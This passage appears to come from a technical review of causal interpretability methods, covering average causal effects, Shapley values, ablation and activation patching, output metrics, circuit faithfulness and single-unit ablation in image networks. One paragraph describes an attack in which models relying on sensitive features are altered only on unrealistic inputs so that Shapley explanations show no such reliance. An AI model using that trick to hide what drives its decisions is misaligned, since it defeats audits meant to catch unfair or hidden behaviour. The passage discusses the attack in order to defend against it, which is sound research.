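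The test gives less support to the other scores. The second number has a higher ACE score than the first (0.72 against 0.48), although replacing the second changed far fewer predictions. The reported error rates are also puzzling. They rise from 0.01059 to 0.01072 when noise replaces the second number. If these are shares of wrong predictions, as the accuracy of 98.94% suggests, the rise amounts to 130 extra errors in a million, although only 9 predictions changed.

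The third experiment used NASA flight recordings and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another recurrent design, which predicted each flight's trajectory. In one flight, the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway, and the plane accelerated sharply after touchdown. The method found strong effects on the plane's sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown from its sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. This matched the flight data report. The method showed no clear pattern for a normal flight, and Integrated Gradients showed no stark difference between the two flights. The result is plausible, but it comes from comparing two flights by eye.

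The fourth experiment used a decoder that draws handwritten digits from ten class variables, one for each digit, and ten continuous variables for style. Switching on a digit's class variable had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears. With the digit fixed at 8, one style variable controlled rotation and another controlled size, while the others had no visible effect. The researchers could check these effects by looking at the images, so the experiment supports their definition of the ACE. It doesn't test the Taylor approximation, because they knew the distribution of the inputs and sampled from it directly.

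### Do the inputs cause one another?

The method assumes that forcing one input to a value leaves the others unchanged. This seems wrong for many kinds of data. For example, a network that predicts income may take a person's education and job as inputs, and their education affects their job.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the real feature from the number that a user enters into the model. Education may affect a person's job, but changing the number in the education field doesn't change the number in the job field. The assumption is therefore true by construction for an ordinary feedforward network, so we don't need to know how the real features are related. But as with the crime forecast, the ACE doesn't measure the effect of real education.

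### Combinations that never occur

Forcing one input to a value while the others keep their usual distribution can produce impossible cases. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Setting the licence input to "yes" for everyone creates licensed drivers under 16. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

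Most of the debate about this concerns Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is its average contribution when inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. Researchers must average out the inputs not yet added, using either their usual distribution, as in the ACE, or their distribution given the values already added, which avoids impossible combinations of inputs.

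Janzing and colleagues show that computing Shapley values by conditioning on observed inputs can give credit to an input the function ignores. Let f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, and let the two inputs be both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Observing x_2 = 1 reveals that x_1 = 1, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. For the input (1, 1), x_2 therefore contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Setting x_2 by intervention leaves x_1 equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the interventional Shapley value and the ACE of x_2 are both 0.

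This is a convincing argument for forcing when the goal is to find out what a network computes. But the forced calculation relies on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes an earlier attack on models that based their decisions only on sensitive features such as racial background. The attackers changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, and the Shapley values then attributed no influence to the sensitive features.

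Taufiq and colleagues propose forcing the value but averaging only over realistic combinations. They report that their method resists such manipulation and is less sensitive to correlations than earlier methods that stay within the data. But it can't remove the conflict entirely. In the example with two identical inputs, the only realistic case with x_2 = 1 is (1, 1), so the restricted average is 1 and the unused input gets 0.25 again.

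Rozenfeld considers the conditional choice unsound and the problem of impossible inputs only a practical one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both choices, including that the conditional one requires a further model of how the features are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two choices as measuring different things and recommends that every paper state which one it computes.

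The Taylor approximation adds another problem because it uses the network's value and curvature at the average input, and the average MNIST image is a grey blur that resembles no digit. Averaging the network's outputs directly at least uses real images, with one pixel changed in each.

### Networks made of straight pieces

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume smooth activation functions, but ReLU has a corner at zero. A network built only from ReLU units and weighted sums is linear within each region of its input space and bends only at the borders between regions, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The curvature term then vanishes, and the estimate reduces to f(μ), the output for the average input.

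One example is y = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), where x_2 is −2 or 2 with equal probability and x_1 ranges from −1 to 1. Forcing x_1 to 1 gives an output of 0 or 3, with a mean of 1.5. The baseline is 1, so the true ACE is 0.5. The approximation sets x_2 to its mean of 0, which gives an output of ReLU(1) = 1 and a baseline of 0.25. The estimated ACE is therefore 0.75. For x_1 = −1, the true ACE is −0.5 and the estimate is −0.25.

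A softmax or sigmoid function at the output makes the second derivatives nonzero again, but they reflect only the curvature of that last function, not the corners inside the network. This affects the Iris experiment, whose network used ReLU, but not the GRU, which is smooth because it used sigmoid activations. For a ReLU network, direct averaging is safer.

### Later measures built on the ACE

*Contrastive ACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to hidden units. It splits an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a classifier that takes those features as input. The features are hidden units of the whole network but inputs to the second part, so the 2019 formula applies to them unchanged. Each image gets a list of ACEs, one per feature. During training, a penalty makes these lists more similar for images of the same class and less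 similar for images of different classes. The aim is a classifier that still works when the style of the images changes.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, wanted to measure effects that pass from one input through another, such as the effect of social background on predicted income through education. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so they add connections that follow a causal graph supplied by the researcher and train them along with the rest of the network. They define the ACE as the difference between two chosen interventions. For the direct effect, they change x_i and keep the inputs that depend on it at their baseline values. For the indirect effect, they change those dependent inputs and keep x_i at its baseline.

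They describe the ACE as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which fails when the inputs interact. Suppose z copies x, y = xz, and an intervention changes x from 0 to 1. The output y rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But changing x alone gives y = 1 × 0 = 0, so the direct effect is 0, and changing z alone gives y = 0 × 1 = 0, so the indirect effect is also 0.

On a data set of protein measurements, their method had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the 2019 method. However, they measured error against causal effects in the data, while the 2019 method measures effects in the network. If a network has learned the wrong relationships, the 2019 method can measure its effects exactly and still have a high error in this comparison.

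Reddy and colleagues also cut the computing time on one set of flight simulations from 176 minutes to 3, partly by replacing the Hessian with a product of first derivatives. The product comes from least-squares fitting, where it approximates the curvature of the squared error, not of the network's output. For f = 2x, the true second derivative is 0, but the replacement gives 4. With a linear function, the error is the same for every forced value, so it cancels out of the ACE, but with a curved function it may not cancel.

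*Neural Networks Decoded* departs furthest from the original definition. It defines the ACE for a group of layers and uses softmax to turn their activations into probabilities. For each input, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after and before an intervention, multiplies it by a weight |Δ|, the absolute change in the probabilities, and averages over the inputs. The paper calls the divergence "signed", but neither the divergence nor |Δ| can be negative, so the ACE can't be negative either.

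Suppose one intervention raises the probability of one of two classes from 0.5 to 0.9, and another lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. The difference of means is +0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second. In both cases the divergence is 0.368 and |Δ| is 0.4, and multiplying them gives a score of 0.147. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that supports a class from one that counts against it. But unlike in the usual ACE, opposite effects on different inputs can't cancel out.

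## What replaces the activation, and how the change is scored

An ablated component still needs a value, because later parts of the network take it as input. The experimenter has to choose that value, a way to score the change in the output, and a set of inputs to average the scores over. Different choices can give different measured effects for the same network.

If h(x) is a component's natural activation on input x and r is the value that replaces it, the effect of the ablation on the mean output is

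E[y | do(h = r)] − E[y].

This is an ACE with the undisturbed network as its baseline.

### Six replacement values

The last column of the table shows what each replacement does to unit h1 in the coin network, where h1 copies the coin x, h2 = ReLU(x − h1), and y = h1 + h2. The mean output is 0.5 when nothing is replaced.

| Replacement | Value of r | Question it answers | Change in mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
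| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component outputs nothing? | 0 |
| Mean | E[h(X′)] | What happens if it has the same typical value on every input? | +0.25 |
| Random sample | h(X′), with X′ drawn independently of x | What happens if it has its value from an unrelated input? | +0.25 |
| Paired input | h(x*), with x* chosen to match x (here x* = 1 − x) | Does it carry the detail in which the two inputs differ? | +0.5 |
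| Added noise | h(x) + ε (here ε is normal with standard deviation 1) | How much does blurring its information matter? | +0.40 |
| Learned constant | the constant a* with the lowest loss | How well could the network do without its information? | 0 |

Zero ablation doesn't change the output, because h2 makes up for the loss whenever x is 1. With mean ablation, h1 is 0.5 on both inputs. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0 and stays at 1 when x is 1, so its mean is 0.75. Replacing h1 with a random sample gives the same mean, because the output is 0 only if the real coin and the sampled coin both show 0, which happens a quarter of the time. With added noise, h2 cancels negative values of ε but not positive ones.

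Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that it has no special meaning for most activations. A ReLU unit is an exception, since zero is its "off" state. An attention head's average output may be far from zero, and later layers may rely on that average.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across inputs, while zero ablation also removes what is constant. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation of this connection therefore leaves the output unchanged, which makes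 the connection look irrelevant, but zero ablation breaks the model. An earlier study had concluded that three automated search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover the correct set of connections. Miller and colleagues found that all three recovered it perfectly once the correct set was also defined by resampling.

The learned constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the network needs. Spoofing puts in false information, so that later layers treat x as a different input or receive a combination they never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson choose

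a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the network's normal output, M(X, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a loss that measures the difference between them. No replacement drawn independently of the input can have a lower expected loss. The loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

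Mean ablation of h1 raises the squared-error loss by 0.125 and resampling raises it by 0.25, but replacing h1 with the constant 0 leaves it unchanged. By this definition, the entire increase from mean ablation and resampling is spoofing.

Li and Janson also tested their method on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 17.7% of that with resampling and 33.0% of that with mean ablation. Much of what the standard methods measure in this task is therefore harm done by the replacement.

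This is a good reason to use a learned constant when the question is what the network could do without a component. But a component with a perfect backup then scores zero, as h1 does, even if the network normally relies on it. The learned constant may also be a strange value. In the coin network, fixing h1 at −100 doesn't change the output either, because h2 becomes 100 or 101 to compensate.

### Patching in two directions

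Paired inputs let researchers ask a narrower question. Activation patching, which makes the same swap as an interchange intervention, uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in some chosen detail.

The choice of prompt pair determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows which components process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows which ones process the language. A component that has the same activation on both prompts won't show up, however important it is.

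The replacement also carries some information about the original input. In the coin network, h1 receives 1 − x, which determines x. Li and Janson call this partial ablation because the replacement depends on the input.

Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to test necessity. If the behaviour breaks with everything else intact, the network needed the clean value. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test sufficiency. If the behaviour returns even though everything else started out corrupted, the clean value was enough to restore it. Despite the names, neither method has to involve random noise.

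The directions can give opposite results. Suppose a component C takes input from two others, A and B, and all three have activation 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How C works | Corrupted A in the clean run | Clean A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C falls to 0: A is necessary | C stays at 0: A is not sufficient |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1: A is not necessary | C rises to 1: A is sufficient |

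The unit h1 behaves like A in the second row. If the clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0, patching the corrupted h1 into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because h2 compensates. Patching the clean h1 into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1.

A component can be sufficient to restore the answer even if it relies on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring only the head does not help while "Peace" is still corrupted.

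In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched activations from a sound classifier's run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into its run on a recording of rain. Patching the first feedforward module raised the vacuum cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction to vacuum cleaner. Patching either of the next two modules also changed the prediction. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction. The experiment shows that each patch is sufficient to change the prediction, but testing whether any of the three modules is necessary would require patching activations from the rain run into the vacuum cleaner run.

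Some tasks have no natural pair of clean and corrupted inputs, but preference data provides one because people have already marked one answer as better than another. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score such answers, uses the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected answer as the corrupted one. It uses zero ablation when there is no pair.

### Four ways to score a change

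For a language model, the usual output metrics are:

- the probability p of the correct answer
- the logit difference d, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer
- the loss, −log p
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's output probabilities before and after the intervention

If only two answers have a realistic chance, p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The table shows how p changes when removing a component lowers the logit difference, d, by 2.

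| Logit difference | Probability | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 0.9997 → 0.9975 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 → 2 | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| −4 → −6 | 0.018 → 0.002 | 0.016 | 1.984 |

The component does the same thing in every row, but its effect on the probability varies by a factor of more than 200. On an easy prompt, the component seems to do nothing because the network is almost certain and the probability is saturated. The loss saturates only when the network is nearly certain of the correct answer. Accuracy, which is how often the correct answer comes first, changes only in the third row.

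Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is roughly a linear function of the residual stream, to which each component adds its output. A component that adds a fixed amount to the stream therefore changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the rest of the network is doing.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched clean activations of individual attention heads into corrupted IOI runs and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they used probability, they missed one head that is known to lower the correct name's score. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03,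 and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. This head lowered it by 0.022. They detected the head when they used the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

But the logit difference can reward a patch that merely breaks the network. Researchers often convert it into a recovery score, which Asiaee writes as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g is the logit difference or another score. Suppose g is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that leaves the network with no preference between the two answers brings g to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately would show that the correct answer had gained nothing. Asiaee also clips the score to the range from 0 to 1, because his confidence bounds require a bounded score. As a result, a head that pushes the output further from the correct answer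 scores the same as a head that does nothing.

KL divergence measures change across the whole output distribution, which is useful when no single wrong answer stands out. It is never negative, so we can't use it to tell whether a component helps or hurts. It also includes changes unrelated to the task. In IOI, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Replacing that head's activation affects the KL divergence and the probability of the correct name, but not the logit difference.

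The choice of metric can affect where in a sentence a network seems to retrieve a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this happens mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda calculated the ratio of the total patching effect at that token to the effect at the middle tokens of the subject in GPT-2 XL. The ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used noise to corrupt the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability but less important by logit difference.

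### Averaging over inputs

Mean and resample ablation can give a score of zero to a component that determines the whole output, because increases and decreases in the output cancel in the average. Suppose we remove h2 from the coin network, so that y = h1. Mean ablation of h1 then raises the output from 0 to 0.5 on one input and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 on the other, so the average change is zero. The same happens whenever the output is a straight-line function of the component and the rest of the network doesn't interact with it.

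We can avoid this by measuring each change relative to the correct answer for that input. If the correct answer is 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, mean ablation moves the output 0.5 in the wrong direction both times, so the average harm is 0.5. A logit difference measures change this way if the experimenter always subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the correct answer's.

Effects can still cancel in the average if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The standard deviation distinguishes such a component from one that does nothing, so studies should report it as well as the mean, and preferably plot the individual effects.

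Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 Small, meaning a set of components and connections that other researchers had identified as responsible for IOI. A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. On average, the circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour well, but faithfulness varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts. A few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent.

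Such outliers make the order of the calculation important. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. The original IOI study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they reversed the order.

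The choice of inputs also affects the results. The IOI circuit scored higher on prompts with the two names in one order than in the other. Its score also rose with the number of prompts Miller and colleagues used to calculate the replacement means. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy the correct name when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, but almost all their techniques found these heads when they corrupted the other two names instead. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit that an automated method found.

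### How far the choices change conclusions

The original IOI study reported a faithfulness of 87% for its circuit. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit using other reasonable procedures and got results above 100% and below 0%. They varied whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to replace activations with means or samples, and whether to ablate at every token position. Ablating single connections at specific positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median faithfulness well above 100%. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

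How an experimenter corrupts the prompt can matter as much. In the factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the subject's encoding with replacing the subject, such as using the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. The peak effect in the middle feedforward layers was two to five times higher with noise. Noise also produced a clear peak around layer 16 that almost disappeared when they replaced the subject.

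*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran an automated circuit search on a Llama model and changed both the replacement and the way the search combined scores across prompts. One of the resulting circuits and the typical circuit shared only 8.6% of all the connections found in either (a Jaccard similarity of 0.086). Because both settings changed at once, we can't tell how much the replacement contributed to the difference.

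*Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by patching corrupted activations into every connection outside the circuit. With mean ablation instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still had an accuracy of 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the ablation method as more connections are ablated.

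Other results depend less on the choice of replacement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had seen sums with answers 1 too high and continued the pattern. Ablating a few attention heads stopped the models from adding the extra 1. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt all reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%.

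Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models. They used zero ablation, but subtracted the damage caused by ablating a random set of the same size and with the same types of component:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / normal accuracy.

One main finding was that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and feedforward blocks did about as much damage as ablating another task's circuit. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. The random control probably helps, because some of the harm from unnatural values affects both sides of the comparison.

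The evidence so far suggests that large effects and comparisons with a matched control are fairly robust to the choice of method. Exact faithfulness scores, and whether a particular connection belongs to a circuit, depend on it much more. A study of either should repeat its main result with a second type of replacement and a second metric.

### Activations that no input produces

A more basic objection is that overwriting activations directly can create combinations that no input would produce, and the network's response to them may be misleading. This concern led Harradon and colleagues to intervene through autoencoders. Zero ablation is most often blamed for the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling from the same task, which requires paired examples, as a way to avoid it. But a sampled value can also be inconsistent with the rest of the layer.

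*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single units will eventually produce unnatural activations in almost any layer. If the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Only a rectangular region with sides parallel to the axes avoids this. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three produced activations further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain.

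Some of these departures are harmless. If a later layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. In the coin network, the outgoing weight of h3 is 0, so we could set h3 to a million without affecting y. Grant and colleagues also count a change as harmless if it affects only the size of a value and the rest of the network uses only the sign. They stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter the calculation in between.

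Departures are harmful when they activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues built a small network in which four numbers (a, b, c, d) feed three units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" if it is zero. To turn a B into an A, the intervention adds the average A activation minus the average B activation.

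| Activation | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the two natural As: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

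The intervention seems to work on both B inputs, but on the first it works only through u3, which is never active on a natural input, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A. Grant and colleagues make this criticism of the intervention in general, although on the second input the answer changes through u1, which is also active on natural A inputs. The last row shows that mean ablation can mislead too, since the network classifies the average of two A activations as B.

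An unnatural activation can also have a delayed effect. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a second layer that also receives a context value. After the intervention on the first B, the network answers "A" in some contexts and a third class, "C", in others. Without the intervention, it would not answer "C" in those contexts. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would miss the change to "C".

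Zhang and Nanda found signs of such disruption in GPT-2 Small. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the correct name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. When a different name replaced the second mention of the subject, the heads kept the same attention pattern with the two names swapped. When random noise was added at that position instead, they split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit difference after the name change (1.04), but only about half of it after the noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it supports their advice to replace words rather than add noise.

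As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search, the method that learns which directions in a layer carry a variable. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the variables have the values that the swap should produce. The penalty then pulls the patched activation ĥ towards their average, h_CL:

penalty = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment on a version of the penalty alone. The distance between the patched and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for the standard method. The learned alignment also worked better on classes left out of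 training.

The penalty reduces the risk but does not remove it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small departure can still activate an unused pathway, and that they have no general test for which departures are harmful. Their target can also be unnatural because it is an average. In their example, the average of the two As gets the answer "B". The penalty also does not help with ordinary ablation, which has no alignment to train. For ablation, it is more useful to check whether the intervention switches on units that are silent on natural inputs and to repeat the intervention in several contexts, both of which they also suggest.

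## What ablating single units has shown

Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to all the others. It is natural to suppose that the network relies on these units to recognise the class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by removing units one at a time. They measured how specialised a unit is with a selectivity index:

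selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

The researchers set each unit to zero and recorded the change in loss on test images. They tested a small network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, they treated a whole filter as one unit and zeroed it at every position, as did the other image studies described below.

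A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing selective filters did less harm than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand networks could be misleading.

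The CIFAR-10 experiments used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in those networks, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 Small. The difference may be due to the CIFAR-10 networks' use of ReLU, for which zero is the "off" state.

Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly under ablation than the five that did worst.

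### Losses on single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

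Overall accuracy averages over the classes, so it understates a loss that falls on only a few of them. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes. Removing filter A lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class and leaves the rest unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 2 points. Removing filter B lowers accuracy by 3 points on every class, so overall accuracy falls by 3 points. B therefore matters more for overall accuracy, even though removing A does much more damage to one class.

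The same reversal appears in AlexNet. The more selective a filter was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the class most affected. The two studies are therefore compatible, because selectivity predicts a filter's causal effect on particular classes but not its average effect across all classes.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because accuracy on 200 test images per class fluctuates by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's coordinates at random, zeroed one of the rotated coordinates, and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a filter, so chance alone can't explain the result. They also removed filters one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about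 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

Ablation can still underestimate a unit's importance if the network has a duplicate of it elsewhere. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results. Ablating a trained network also can't show whether it had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them perform worse. So a network may rely on its selective units even though another network could do the same task without them.

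### Removing and adding objects

Narendra and colleagues ranked the filters of an image classifier using a fitted model. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked filters by removing them from the classifier itself. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of an existing version of VGG-16 that recognises the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the filters on training images, then removed groups of them and measured the effect on separate images, so that chance results in the ranking would not inflate the measured damage. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

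| Filters removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

These 20 filters are necessary for the network to recognise ski resorts, and nearly sufficient. The pattern held across classes. On average, removing the top 20 filters for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

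The four most important filters for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and each could also help to identify other places. In general, the filters that best matched a recognisable concept were important to many classes. The labels are loose, however, because Bau and colleagues counted a filter as matching a concept if the areas where it was most active overlapped the areas where the object appeared by at least 4%. The ablations are stronger evidence than the labels because they measure the filters' effects.

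The researchers also studied an image generator trained on photographs of churches. In a generator, the filters act before the picture exists, so a "tree filter" helps draw trees rather than detect them. Zeroing the 20 filters that best matched trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had been. Almost half the tree pixels remained, so other filters must also draw trees.

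When researchers forced 20 door filters to a high value, the effect depended on the location in the image. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially in place of windows, but almost never in trees or the sky. Averaging the effect over all positions would hide this difference.

Some filters make generated pictures worse. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of image generators, ablating 20 filters associated with visible flaws improved an image-quality score from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Ablating 20 random filters barely changed the score (43.17). The study also found that ablation could erase most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made the tables and chairs smaller.

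### Contributions instead of activations

A unit can be active without affecting the output. In the coin network, h3 is 1 whenever x is 1, but it has no effect on y. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore use their method, CODEC, to look for patterns in units' contributions to the output rather than in their activations.

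They first choose a single number to explain, which for an image classifier is the logit of the class it ranks first. They use Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each filter in a layer adds to or subtracts from that logit on each image, and sum the estimates over all positions. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with skip connections, they did this for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. An autoencoder then approximates the list of contributions for each image, c, as

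c ≈ D·z.

Each column of D is a mode, a group of filters that tend to contribute together. The list z gives the strength of each mode for that image, and training pushes most of its entries to zero. D had three times as many modes as the layer had filters, and on average the modes accounted for 85% of the variance in the contributions.

In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than activations were. Contributions also showed when an active filter lowered the logit, which ReLU activations can't show because they are never negative. In early layers, filters that strongly raised the logit at some positions tended to strongly lower it at others, and this tendency weakened in later layers. The modes built from contributions matched ImageNet classes more closely than those built from activations, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder never received the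 class labels.

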